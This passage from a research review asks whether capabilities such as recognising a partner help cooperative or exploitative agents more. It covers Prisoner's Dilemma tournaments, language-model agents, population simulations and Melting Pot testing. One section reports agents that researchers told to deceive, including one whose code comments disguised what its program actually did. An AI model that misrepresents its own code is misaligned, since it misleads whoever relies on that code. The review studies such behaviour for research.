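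Comparing Borufsen's program with tit-for-tat gives a rough test of whether a capability helps a cooperator. The program plays much like tit-for-tat, but it can also break out of cycles of retaliation, and every 25 rounds it checks whether its opponent is moving at random or defecting heavily. In the original field these additions seem to have hurt it slightly, since it averaged 2.86 points a round to tit-for-tat's 2.88. With 1% noise, or in the field of 272, it finished ahead of tit-for-tat, so the additions seem to have helped there. Nobody ran the matching comparison for an exploiter.

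### Estimating the value of a feature

Results from a single field of entrants can mislead, so Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) chose theirs at random in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*. In each of 11,400 trials, they drew between 3 and 195 entrants from a library of 195 strategies and ran four tournaments with them: one standard, one with noise, one with matches that ended at random, and one with both. This made 45,600 tournaments in all. The number of rounds and repeats also varied, and no strategy played against a copy of itself.

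No strategy did well in every type of tournament. In the standard type, ten of the top 15 were strategies that earlier researchers had trained by machine learning. They had an advantage because their training opponents came from the same library as their tournament opponents. Two others in the top 15 had access to the match length and defected in the last two rounds.

Glynatsi and colleagues explain the success of the trained strategies by citing earlier work by Harper and colleagues, who found that such strategies cooperated with strong opponents and exploited weak ones. If so, a single agent can use its ability to adapt to an opponent both to cooperate and to exploit. Strategies designed to extort a larger share from every opponent generally did badly because they could not return to cooperation when they met a strong one.

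Glynatsi and colleagues then used regression to estimate how much a strategy's rank changes with one feature when the others stay the same. They scaled rank from 0 for first place to 1 for last, so a negative coefficient means the feature is associated with a better finish. The features included memory use, which is the number of past rounds a strategy considers divided by the length of the match, and forgiveness, which is the probability of cooperating right after being exploited.

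In standard tournaments, the coefficient for memory use was −0.010, so in a field of 101 entrants, a strategy that used the whole history would finish about one place above an otherwise similar strategy that used none of it. The coefficient for forgiveness was 0.297, so a strategy that always forgave would finish about 30 places below one that never did. These estimates depend less on any particular field because they average over thousands of populations with randomly varied entrants.

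These results are still correlations. Strategies with long memories differ from the rest in many other ways, including how people designed or trained them. An ablation would take one strategy, shorten its memory and enter both versions in the same tournaments. A trained design called Gambler comes close to this because its versions look back over different numbers of moves. In standard tournaments, the version with the longer look-back had a median rank of 0.022, compared with 0.037 for a shorter one. But the versions were trained separately, so they may differ in more than their use of memory.

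A strategy benefits from memory by behaving differently, for example by forgiving some partners and not others. The regression holds the overall rate of forgiveness constant, so it may also understate this benefit. A coefficient close to zero therefore doesn't prove that memory is nearly useless.

To estimate differential benefit, a researcher would also have to let the effect of memory differ between cooperators and exploiters. Let *M* be a strategy's memory use, and let *X* be 1 for an exploiter and 0 for a cooperator. The regression would then be

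score = *a* + *bM* + *cX* + *dMX*

A full memory adds *b* points to a cooperator's score and *b* + *d* to an exploiter's, so the estimated differential benefit is −*d*. Glynatsi and colleagues did not include a term for this difference, but they have published their data, so other researchers could add one.

### Language models against classic strategies

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports seven tournaments that mixed classic strategies with language models. The models made 31,949 decisions. Six of the tournaments began with 24 agents: two copies each of ten classic strategies, an OpenAI model and one of Google's Gemini models. One classic strategy, Bayesian, estimates which of four simple strategies its opponent is playing and chooses the best response. Each tournament had five round-robin phases, and after each phase the more successful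 types gained copies at the expense of the others.

Before every move, a model received the rules, the payoffs, the chance that the match would end and the moves so far. It was instructed to maximise its total score, and it wrote a short explanation before choosing. The central experiment tested basic models (GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash) and advanced models (GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash), each at both a 10% and a 25% chance of a match ending after each round. Matches therefore lasted about ten or four rounds on average. Two further tournaments used only the advanced models. In one, matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round. In the other, the chance was 10%, and a random player was put back into the population after each phase.

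In this table, cooperation is the share of moves on which the model cooperated, and ranks are out of the 12 types of agent:

| Models and chance of ending | Gemini: cooperation | Gemini: points per move (rank) | OpenAI: cooperation | OpenAI: points per move (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, 10% | 63% | 2.543 (8th) | 81% | 2.669 (7th) |
| Advanced, 10% | 85% | 2.793 (7th) | 88% | 2.803 (6th) |
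| Basic, 25% | 47% | 2.560 (9th) | 80% | 2.565 (7th) |
| Advanced, 25% | 77% | 2.718 (4th) | 87% | 2.657 (8th) |
| Advanced, 75% | 2% | 2.207 (4th) | 96% | 2.171 (7th) |
| Advanced, 10%, random player returning | 84% | 2.825 (7th) | 87% | 2.745 (8th) |

In the central experiment, the advanced models scored more points per move and cooperated more than the basic ones at both match lengths. Ranks alone would be misleading, because at a 25% chance of ending, the advanced OpenAI model scored 0.09 more points per move than the basic one but placed eighth instead of seventh.

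These figures can't isolate the effect of one capability, because an upgrade changes much more than that. Dispositions may have changed too, since Gemini's cooperation rate rose from 47% to 77% at a 25% chance of ending. The partners also changed, because both companies' models were upgraded together and the populations then developed differently. Treating the figures as a four-cell test, with OpenAI's models as the cooperators and Google's as the exploiters, would give a differential benefit of −0.12 points per move at a 10% chance of ending and −0.07 at 25%, because Google's models gained more from the upgrade.

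Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so chance could also have affected the results. Against Grim Trigger, a strategy that never cooperates again after one defection, the advanced Gemini model cooperated slightly more than the basic one but averaged fewer points a match (21.9 compared with 24.6). Differences in match length may explain much of that gap. The study therefore supports only the conclusion that the newer models scored more points and cooperated more in these runs. It doesn't identify the skill responsible, and none of the models is still current.

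The tournament with a 75% chance of ending after each round produced the sharpest contrast. In a match against tit-for-tat, a steady cooperator could expect 4 points and a constant defector 5.3. Gemini defected almost every time and held 16 of the 24 places by the last phase. GPT-4o mini cooperated on 96% of its moves and had died out by the third phase. Their average scores look similar only because Gemini's includes the later phases, when defectors mostly met other defectors, and GPT-4o mini's does not.

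Payne and Alloui-Cros call GPT-4o mini trusting, which describes a disposition, and suggest it was naive, which describes a lack of capability. The scores can't show which was responsible.

In the seventh tournament, each match had a 10% chance of ending after each round. The tournament began with four copies each of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, the Bayesian strategy and a random player. All three models cooperated on more than 90% of their moves. After being exploited, Claude cooperated on the next move 63% of the time, GPT-4o mini 47% and Gemini 9%. Gemini, the least forgiving model, finished with six copies, as did the Bayesian strategy. Claude, the most forgiving, finished with five, and GPT-4o mini with three.

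Payne and Alloui-Cros also had two language models classify a tenth of the explanations. About 95% of Gemini's explanations and 76% of those from OpenAI's models mentioned how long the match might last. In one explanation, Gemini miscalculated the expected length of a match with a 75% chance of ending after each round, getting four rounds instead of 1.3, and then cooperated. Payne and Alloui-Cros take such mistakes as evidence that the written reasoning guides the move.

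They also found that right after an opponent defected, OpenAI's models retaliated 76% of the time if their explanation discussed the opponent's strategy, and never if it did not. This suggests that thinking about the opponent helped these mostly cooperative models defend themselves. But the models chose when to think about the opponent, and may have done so mainly when they already had reason to retaliate. An ablation would require that reasoning in some matches and prevent it in others. It would also need cooperative and exploitative versions of the same model, much as Willis and colleagues assigned different attitudes to their agents in a 2025 tournament.

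## What do population simulations add?

A payoff table gives each agent's score in whatever population mix the tester assumes. In practice the mix changes as people copy the agents that score well, and every agent's score then shifts because it meets different partners. For example, a strategy that profits from trusting partners runs out of them as it spreads. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournament with very short matches, the defecting Gemini model ended up playing mostly against other defectors.

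A population simulation follows this process over many rounds of play and copying. It can show whether a capability helps cooperators spread, or survive once they have spread. The differential benefit measures neither, because it compares payoffs in one fixed population.

### Three rules for copying success

Replicator dynamics is the simplest rule. It treats the population as infinitely large and follows only the share of each type. If type *i* has share *x*<sub>i</sub> and average payoff *u*<sub>i</sub>, and *ū* is the average payoff in the whole population, the share changes at the rate

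d*x*<sub>i</sub>/d*t* = *x*<sub>i</sub>(*u*<sub>i</sub> − *ū*)

A type's share of the population grows if it earns more than the average and shrinks if it earns less. There is no randomness, so the same starting mix always leads to the same result. A discrete version multiplies each type's share by *u*<sub>i</sub>/*ū* every generation, where *u*<sub>i</sub> is the type's payoff and *ū* is the population average.

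The Moran process works with a finite population and includes luck:

1. Every agent plays the others, and the program works out its average payoff.
2. The program picks one agent to copy, with a probability proportional to its payoff.
3. It picks another agent with equal probability for all, and replaces that agent with the copy.
4. It repeats these steps until fixation, when one type has taken over the whole population.

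If all payoffs were equal, each original agent would be equally likely to be the ancestor of the final population, so a type's probability of taking over the population (fixation) would equal its initial share. A takeover rate means little unless it is compared with this neutral value. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) ran the Moran process 500 times per condition, with 12 agents that were aggressive, cooperative or neutral. Some runs began with eight aggressive agents, so the neutral value for an aggressive takeover was 67%. If aggressive agents took over in 60% of those runs, selection would have worked slightly against them, even though they won most of the time.

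Payoff-biased imitation is closer to how people choose products. A user with payoff *π* looks at another user with payoff *π*′ and copies that user's choice with probability

1/(1 + e<sup>−*β*(*π*′ − *π*)</sup>)

The number *β* is the strength of selection. When the other user is 1 point ahead, the probability of copying is 56% at *β* = 0.25, 73% at *β* = 1 and 98% at *β* = 4. At *β* = 0 users copy each other at random.

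The choice of rule can affect the results. Imitation depends on differences in payoff, while the Moran process depends on ratios, so giving every player an extra 100 points would leave imitation unchanged but make selection in the Moran process very weak. Many simulations also include mutation, where an agent occasionally changes type at random. Mutation can bring back a type that has died out, so the tester reports the average mix of types over a long period instead of the probability of fixation.

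### When can tit-for-tat spread?

Take the ten-round matches again, in a population that contains only tit-for-tat players, with share *x*, and constant defectors. The average payoffs are

- tit-for-tat: 30*x* + 9(1 − *x*)
- constant defector: 14*x* + 10(1 − *x*)

Tit-for-tat players and defectors earn the same when the tit-for-tat share *x* is 1/17, or about 5.9%. Above that share, tit-for-tat players earn more and spread, and below it they die out. Under the discrete version of replicator dynamics, a starting share of 10% grows to 31% after ten generations and 90% after sixteen, while a starting share of 5% falls to 4.1% after ten and 3.3% after sixteen.

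Now suppose that a tit-for-tat player spots a defector before the match with probability *q*, and never mistakes a cooperator for one. When it spots a defector it defects from the first round, which gives both players 10 points. On average it now earns 9 + *q* points against a defector, and the defector earns 14 − 4*q*. Tit-for-tat then spreads if

*x*(16 + 4*q*) > (1 − *x*)(1 − *q*)

The left side is what tit-for-tat players gain over defectors when both meet a tit-for-tat partner, and the right side is what they lose when both meet a defector. Solving for *x* gives a threshold of (1 − *q*)/(17 + 3*q*). At *q* = 0.5 this is 2.7%, less than half the original 5.9%, and at *q* = 1 tit-for-tat spreads from any share above zero.

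In a small population the tester can calculate the probability of fixation as well. Let *r*<sub>i</sub> be a defector's payoff divided by a tit-for-tat player's payoff when there are *i* tit-for-tat players among *N* agents. A single tit-for-tat player takes over with probability

1/(1 + *r*<sub>1</sub> + *r*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>2</sub> + … + *r*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>2</sub>⋯*r*<sub>N−1</sub>)

If every ratio is 1, the formula gives 1/*N*, the neutral value. The table below shows the results for 12 agents, using expected payoffs. The last column assumes that mutations are equally likely in both directions and so rare that the population nearly always consists of a single type.

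| Who recognises partners | Share tit-for-tat needs to spread | One tit-for-tat player among 11 defectors takes over | One defector among 11 tit-for-tat players takes over | Time the population is all tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5.9% | 15.7% | 0.28% | 98.2% |
| Tit-for-tat players, half the time | 2.7% | 19.4% | 0.10% | 99.5% |
| Tit-for-tat players, always | any | 23.1% | 0.03% | 99.9% |
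| Defectors, always | any | 54.2% | 0.65% | 98.8% |
| Neutral value | | 8.3% | 8.3% | 50% |

A lone tit-for-tat player scores 9 points a match, while the defectors score 10.4. Once there are two tit-for-tat players, they outscore the defectors, so tit-for-tat's chance of taking over the population is nearly twice the neutral value, even when players don't recognise each other.

### When the exploiter's gain helps its rivals

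In the fourth row of the table, only the defectors recognise their partners. As the earlier calculation showed, a defector usually gains far more from this skill than a tit-for-tat player does. Yet giving the skill to defectors raises a lone tit-for-tat player's chance of taking over from 15.7% to 54.2%.

This happens because a defector that chooses to cooperate with a tit-for-tat player gains 16 points, while its partner gains 21. Tit-for-tat players now earn 30 points against everyone. Defectors earn 30 against tit-for-tat players but still only 10 against each other, so they fall behind in any mix of the two types. The differential benefit leaves out the partner's gain, which matters in an evolving population because the partner is also a competitor.

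Recognition can still help an exploiter. It raises a lone defector's chance of taking over a cooperative population from 0.28% to 0.65%, although both figures are far below the neutral value. When tit-for-tat players make up more than about 57% of a large population, recognition narrows their lead over the defectors. If the population also contains unconditional cooperators, a defector with recognition earns 50 points from each of them and outscores tit-for-tat whenever they outnumber defectors. That advantage is temporary, because the unconditional cooperators' share falls relative to tit-for-tat's as long as any defectors remain.

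How important the capability appears therefore depends on which outcome a tester compares with and without it. Giving recognition to defectors more than triples the cooperators' chance of taking over from a single agent, but it hardly changes the long-run mix, which was already 98.2% tit-for-tat. Average long-run welfare rises only from 29.6 to 29.8 points a match. The chance of a takeover is more useful for someone who wants to introduce cooperative agents into a hostile population, while someone who wants to protect an established cooperative population would learn more from how easily a single exploiter can invade it.

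### False alarms

A real detector will sometimes mistake a cooperator for a defector. Suppose this happens with probability *f* whenever one tit-for-tat player meets another, and that the mistaken player defects throughout. It gets 14 points and its partner gets 9, or 10 each if both make the mistake, instead of 30 each. Averaged over all cases, a player in such a match earns 30 − 37*f* + 17*f*² points, and the threshold becomes

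(1 − *q*)/(17 + 3*q* − 37*f* + 17*f*²)

With *q* = 0.5, a false-alarm rate of 10% raises the threshold from 2.7% to 3.3%. A rate of about 32% brings the threshold back to the original 5.9%. False alarms have little effect at this stage because cooperators are rare, so few matches can produce one.

False alarms do much more harm once cooperation is common. In a population made up entirely of tit-for-tat players with this detector, the average score falls from 30 points to 26.5. A player without the detector would score 27.9 there, because it never defects first by mistake. A single tit-for-tat player that adopts the detector gains *q* points for each defector it meets and loses 16*f* for each ordinary tit-for-tat player. With these error rates, it does worse than it would without the detector once tit-for-tat players exceed 24% of the population. A simulation that included both versions of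 tit-for-tat could therefore show the detector spreading at first, helping cooperators to become established, and then disappearing.

To predict what a detector will do, the tester needs both the share of defectors it catches and the share of cooperators it wrongly accuses, not just a single accuracy figure.

### Agents that read each other's programs

Some agents could recognise a partner by inspecting its code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other program's source code before choosing a move. To test whether language models understand such code, they first had models read 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time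 when the researchers had removed comments and informative class names, and still 84% of the time when they had replaced nearly all the names in the code with random strings. These accuracy figures combine missed defectors and false alarms, which have very different effects in the threshold formula.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents built on Kimi K2, an open-weight language model, write programs and play. A run consisted of ten meta-rounds. In each one, both agents saw the history and the opponent's previous program, wrote a new program, and let the two programs play. There were ten runs for each pairing of three types of agent:

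- Payoff-maximising agents had instructions to maximise their own score and defend it.
- Cooperative agents also tried to maximise their score, but in the most cooperative way available, without deceiving or harming the opponent. They could defend themselves against exploitation.
- Deceptive agents tried to maximise their score and could mislead the opponent when it paid, including through the way they presented their code.

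The cooperative agents fit this reference's definition of a cooperator well because they looked for mutual gain and could retaliate. The deceptive agents come closest to exploiters. In one run, a deceptive agent planned a program that would predict the opponent's reply to each possible move while its comments described a simple rule of thumb.

The agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the usual payoffs, and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points.

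In both games, all three types of agent generally earned their highest payoffs against cooperative agents. Deceptive and payoff-maximising agents exploited the cooperative agents, but only moderately. Deceptive agents did not substantially outperform their opponents, despite their instructions. Payoff-maximising agents were the strongest in the Coin Game, while the ranking in the Prisoner's Dilemma varied by pairing.

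Applied to these payoffs, replicator dynamics gave different survivors in the two games:

| | Types that survive |
|---|---|
| **Coin Game** | Payoff-maximising only |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | All cooperative or all deceptive, each stable |

The Coin Game result held for every starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, which agents survive depends on the starting mix, because the two stable populations imply a threshold between them, as in the tit-for-tat example. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperative agents did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma because tit-for-tat and its variants are easy to write as programs, whereas the Coin Game requires spatial reasoning that is harder to code.

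This comes close to a test of recognition, but every agent could read its opponent's code, so nobody knows what the agents would have earned without that ability. Their programs also analysed the opponent's code most in the first meta-round and relied more on earlier play after that. A direct test would run the same pairings with the source code hidden and see whether cooperative agents then needed a larger starting share to survive.

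Replicator dynamics also treats the payoff table as exact, although these payoffs are averages over only ten runs. Where two types earn nearly the same, a small error could move the threshold or make a stable population look unstable. A tester can check for this by drawing many plausible payoff tables from the data and repeating the calculation with each. Knowing which type survives is also not enough to judge welfare, since two agents that are willing to deceive may still cooperate when cooperation benefits them.

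### Hundreds of users choosing agents

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who each choose a language model and an attitude for it, either Collective or Selfish. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. The researchers conveyed each attitude with four different words, such as "prosocial" and "benevolent" for Collective, so that the result would not depend on a single word.

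Each model wrote strategies in advance and turned them into programs, 512 for each attitude in each game. The programs then chose the moves during play. This made large groups practical because matches required no further calls to a model, but it also ruled out communication between agents. After each round, each program received the number of others that had cooperated but not their identities, so it could not retaliate against a specific defector as tit-for-tat does.

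All three games offered a choice between cooperating and defecting. The public goods game and the shared-resource game were simpler versions of those described earlier. In the collective-risk game, the group avoided a disaster only if enough members contributed. Users played in groups of 4 or 64 and then changed model and attitude by payoff-biased imitation.

If payoffs had no influence, an even initial split between the attitudes would leave an average of 50% Collective users. This table shows the final shares, including the runs in which Willis and colleagues varied the strength of selection:

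| | Public goods | Collective risk | Shared resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Groups of 4, main result (*β* = 1)** | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Groups of 4, weaker selection (*β* = 0.25) | 53% | 26% | 61% |
| Groups of 4, stronger selection (*β* = 4) | 18% | 24% | 12% |
| **Groups of 64, main result (*β* = 1)** | 11% | 9% | 19% |
| Groups of 64, weaker selection (*β* = 0.25) | 23% | 24% | 36% |
| Groups of 64, stronger selection (*β* = 4) | 4% | 3% | 6% |

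Collective users ended with a smaller share in large groups than in small ones in all three games and at every strength of selection. The gap was usually wide, but in the collective-risk game under weaker selection it was only 2 percentage points, which could be chance. The results for groups of 4 are less certain, since Collective users in the shared-resource game were a majority in the main result but only 12% under stronger selection. Nobody knows how strongly real users respond to differences in payoff, so the effect of group size is better supported than any single percentage.

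Willis and colleagues explain the advantage of small groups partly by group selection. Some small groups happen to contain only Collective agents, do very well, and attract imitators. If half the users are Collective, about one in 16 groups of 4 would be entirely Collective, compared with less than one in ten billion billion groups of 64. But larger groups also weaken the incentive to contribute. If the pot doubles, each unit contributed to the public goods game returns half a unit to the contributor in a group of 4, but only 0.03 in a group of 64.

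One of their checks suggests that lucky grouping was not the main cause. When each agent played 16 games per generation instead of 4, lucky matches had more chance to average out, yet the Collective shares moved by no more than about 2 percentage points. A cleaner test would raise the multiplier to 32 in groups of 64, so that each contribution again returned half a unit to the contributor, and measure how much of the difference remained.

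The share of Collective users was also a poor guide to welfare. Willis and colleagues measured welfare on a scale from the worst possible group outcome (0%) to the best (100%). In the shared-resource game with groups of 4, going from weak to strong selection cut the Collective share from 61% to 12%, but welfare rose from 83% to 94%. Welfare rose because 87% of users had moved to Selfish Gemini strategies, which manage the resource well in small groups. Those strategies were far more likely to cooperate in the first round than the Selfish strategies of the other two models. Under strong selection in groups of 64, however, welfare was 8% in the shared-resource game and 1% in the public goods game.

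This study does not measure whether any capability helps cooperative agents more than exploiters. Users choose between whole models, and a model may spread because it plays more skilfully or because it defects more. In the collective-risk game with groups of 64, for example, Willis and colleagues attribute GPT's success under strong selection to its higher rate of defection, which reflects disposition rather than capability. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), which also studies a collective-risk game, has the same limitation because it treats each language model as one strategy in an evolving population. It also calculates the best possible response to fixed partners, which helps to show whether an agent cooperates because of the incentives or regardless of them.

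To test a capability, researchers could offer simulated users the four agents of the basic design, a Collective and a Selfish version of one model, each with and without the capability. They could then compare the final Collective share and welfare with those from runs in which the capability was unavailable. The simulation would still assume that users can see each other's payoffs and switch freely. In a real market, brand loyalty and switching costs would slow them down.

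### Do newer models make outcomes worse?

Zúñiga Bolívar cites Willis and colleagues for the finding that newer language models worsen outcomes for society. That claim comes from the abstract of the first version of their paper, dated 19 February 2026, which said that more recent models tended to produce worse outcomes than older ones when agents put individual gain first. The main text of the current version does not report this finding, and its three models are all recent.

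The first version tested three state-of-the-art models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini) and three others (DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B). Most of the evidence came from groups in which every agent used the same model, with no selection. In the public goods game, groups of Claude agents told to exploit earned the lowest possible payoff, while DeepSeek groups with the same instruction did well. In the shared-resource game, the three newest models came close to the worst possible outcome unless most agents had the Collective attitude. Llama and Mistral did better.

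However, Mistral's strategies were nearly the same whichever attitude the researchers requested. Its "exploitative" groups may have done better because the model was not capable of following the instruction to exploit. The six models also differed in developer, size and training, not only in age, so the comparison could not show that progress between generations caused the results.

The simulation of users also changed. In the first version, the 64 most successful agents kept their strategies, and the rest copied others in proportion to payoff, with a 10% chance of mutation. Each run stopped when one combination of model and attitude reached 75% of the population, or after 200 generations, and the paper reported the largest combination at that point. In groups of 4, an exploitative combination was the largest in all 100 runs of the public goods game and all 100 runs of the collective-risk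 game. But none of those runs reached the 75% mark, so the final populations were still mixed. The current version reports average shares, which show that a substantial minority of users can remain Collective even where Selfish users outnumber them.

Zúñiga Bolívar found that newer models still tended to cooperate, which appears to conflict with the earlier claim, and suggested that the different selection process or the larger population might explain the difference. Neither is likely to explain it fully, since most of the evidence for the earlier claim involved no selection and some came from groups of only four agents. A better test would take successive models from one developer, confirm that each can follow both a cooperative and an exploitative instruction, and run them all under the same copying rule and in the same group sizes.

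## How are agents tested against a background population of exploiters?

A test against a background population keeps the focal agent's partners fixed, unlike a population simulation. The focal agent doesn't practise with these partners beforehand, so if they are exploiters, the results show how a cooperative agent copes with exploiters it has never encountered.

Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* that an agent among strangers has to both cooperate with partners that reciprocate and withstand partners that try to exploit it. An agent that always defected would be very hard to exploit, but it would miss every chance to cooperate.

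### Resident and visitor modes

The method comes from Melting Pot, a test suite that DeepMind researchers built for agents trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by rewards. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) divides each test scenario into a substrate and a background population of other agents. The substrate is the environment, including the map, the objects on it and the rules for what players can do. Agents may train in the substrate before the test, but never with the background agents. Because the two parts are separate, a tester can replace cooperative partners with exploiters without changing the game.

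The focal agents are the majority in resident mode and the minority in visitor mode. Leibo and colleagues explain why both modes matter with the example of self-driving cars, whose manufacturer can't know in advance whether they will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic.

When the background agents are exploiters, resident mode tests whether a cooperative majority can keep cooperating among themselves without supporting the exploiters. The majority may fail by continuing to give to the exploiters, or by no longer trusting anyone, including one another. Visitor mode tests how well an isolated cooperator limits its losses. It measures little else if every partner exploits, because the cooperator has nobody to cooperate with.

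Tit-for-tat can outscore constant defectors in resident mode but score slightly below them in visitor mode. Suppose that 12 agents play ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma matches, each against all the others. In resident mode, nine tit-for-tat players average 24.3 points a match and three constant defectors average 13.3. In visitor mode, a single tit-for-tat player, like the lone one in the earlier simulation, averages 9 points and the eleven defectors average 10.4.

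The mode also affects the differential benefit. The next table returns to the ability to recognise a partner's strategy, with the last round again unknown to the players. It shows the points per match that each focal agent gains when it and all its copies have the ability:

| Background agents | Focal agents | Cooperator's gain | Exploiter's gain | Differential benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Constant defectors** | 1 of 12 (visitor) | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
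| **Constant defectors** | 9 of 12 (resident) | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| **Tit-for-tat players** | 1 of 12 (visitor) | 0 | 16.0 | −16.0 |
| **Tit-for-tat players** | 9 of 12 (resident) | 0 | 4.4 | −4.4 |

An exploiter gains nothing by recognising other exploiters. A tester who used only exploiters as background agents would therefore conclude that recognition favours cooperators, but only because the test left out the partners an exploiter could use the skill on.

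Resident mode shrinks the effects in this example because most matches are between copies of the focal agent. It also means the four agents of the basic design meet different partners, since resident cooperators mostly meet cooperators and resident exploiters mostly meet exploiters. Visitor mode with a single focal agent avoids this problem, so it is better for measuring differential benefit. To see what happens in a mostly cooperative population, a tester can fill the background with cooperators.

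### Making the background agents

To make a background agent, Leibo and colleagues decide how it should behave and choose rewards that will teach it to behave that way. When a behaviour is too complicated to teach with a single reward, they train several simpler behaviours and link them with a short program. In Clean Up, one of the substrates, berries stop growing if the river gets too dirty, and every player would rather pick berries than clean. For this substrate, they linked simpler behaviours to make an agent that cleans only if others are cleaning.

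In the second step, the researchers train the background agents alongside some extra agents that are likely to behave as the focal agents will. This prepares the background agents for unfamiliar focal agents. In the third step, the researchers run 10 to 30 trial games and reject any agent that hasn't learned the intended behaviour. This check is especially important for exploiters, because an exploiter that hasn't learned to exploit makes every cooperator look robust.

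The first version of Melting Pot had more than 80 scenarios on 21 substrates. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 250 scenarios on over 50 substrates. One of its visitor scenarios puts four players who prefer red berries among twelve who plant green ones. Berries ripen faster when most plants are the same colour, so the visitors have to adopt the majority's colour. This tests whether an agent can adapt to a majority, which is a different skill from resisting exploitation.

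### Putting scores on a common scale

Melting Pot's main measure is the focal agents' average return, the total reward each collects in a game. Returns differ greatly in size from one substrate to another, so the researchers convert them to a scale from 0 to 1:

score = (return − lowest return)/(highest return − lowest return)

An agent that moves at random usually gets the lowest return, and one trained directly on the test scenario to maximise its own return usually gets the highest. Leibo and colleagues call the second kind of agent an "exploiter", but they mean that it exploits the test rather than a partner.

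These reference points sometimes fail. In Clean Up, the specially trained agents did badly because they had learned to pursue only their own reward in a game that requires cooperation. In another substrate, Coins, the random agent's return was so far below zero that all the trained agents seemed to do well by comparison, but when Agapiou and colleagues watched them play, they found that none had learned to cooperate.

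Rescaling can also change who appears to gain more on average. It divides each scenario's differential benefit by the gap between that scenario's highest and lowest returns. This keeps the sign of each result but changes how much each scenario counts in the average. Suppose the differential benefit is +2 in a scenario with a gap of 10 and −6 in a scenario with a gap of 60. The average is −2 before rescaling and +0.05 after, because the two results become +0.2 and −0.1. A study of differential benefit should therefore report the results for each scenario as well as the average.

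### Selfish and prosocial agents in Melting Pot

Leibo and colleagues trained selfish and prosocial versions of three learning algorithms. The selfish versions learned from their own reward, and the prosocial versions learned from the average reward of all players. Overall, the prosocial agents scored lower. In a few games, two of the prosocial algorithms did about as well as their selfish counterparts in training but fell closer to random play in the tests. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had trained only with other cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. In Clean Up, however, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random.

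The prosocial agents had been exploited in a version of the Stag Hunt, among other games. In the Stag Hunt, cooperating gives the highest reward but is risky if the partner doesn't join in. In the tests by Agapiou and colleagues, prosocial agents did best in the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers had changed both the learning algorithms and the set of scenarios, so it isn't clear which change reversed the result. They conclude that to do well throughout the suite, an agent would have to balance self-interest and prosociality according to the circumstances.

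Leibo and colleagues also found that, in visitor scenarios, background agents earned higher returns on average when the visitors were prosocial. The exceptions were two groups of highly collaborative games in which the prosocial agents had never learned to play properly, so their prosociality did not help the background agents.

This comes close to the four-cell design, because any two of the algorithms, each in a selfish and a prosocial version, make four agents that face the same background population. A researcher could use their visitor scores to calculate whether the better algorithm helped the selfish or the prosocial agent more. But an algorithm is a whole way of learning rather than a single capability, and the prosocial agents are imperfect cooperators because their training rewarded total gains whether or not their partners reciprocated.

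### The Concordia Contest

Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues applied the Melting Pot method to language models in a contest for the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference (*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, 2025). The contest used Concordia, a text-based simulation in which agents describe what they want to do. A program called the game master then uses a language model to determine what happens and what each agent observes.

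The contest attracted 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents. All the agents ran on Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, and the organisers limited how many times an agent could call it at each step. Teams could change only the scaffold, so a team with a bigger budget couldn't win by using a better model.

The contest had five environments. The organisers labelled each with tags for the capabilities they expected it to require:

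| Environment | Situation | Tags |
|---|---|---|
| **Reality Show** | Contestants talk and then play short games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation, convention following |
| **Pub Coordination** | Friends with different favourite pubs try to end up in the same one, and a pub may close unexpectedly | Coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
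| **Haggling** | Merchants bargain over the price of fruit | Negotiation, calculation |
| **Labor Collective Action** | Workers choose between striking for better pay and continuing to earn wages | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation |
| **State Formation** | Two villages threatened by raiders negotiate an alliance | Negotiation, persuasion |

During a two-month development phase, teams could submit an agent once a day and see its score. The organisers then evaluated the final agents in 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen, in both resident and visitor modes. They converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1 using the lowest and highest values theoretically possible in each scenario. The mean was 0.426, but results varied widely, and the average in one scenario was close to 0.9.

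The organisers' baseline, the rational agent, ranked 16th out of 26, but only five submissions scored significantly higher. These five gains are the contest's best evidence that a scaffold alone can improve an agent's results, because every agent used the same model.

As in Axelrod's tournaments, the ranking depended on who else was playing. In the final round, the five best submissions and the baseline played one another. An agent called MegaMind, which chose among several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents, had ranked first in the evaluation. In the final it came last on the same rating system, behind the baseline, though it came fourth under other ranking methods. The winner, which looked for common ground while keeping its own profit in mind, had ranked fourth in the evaluation.

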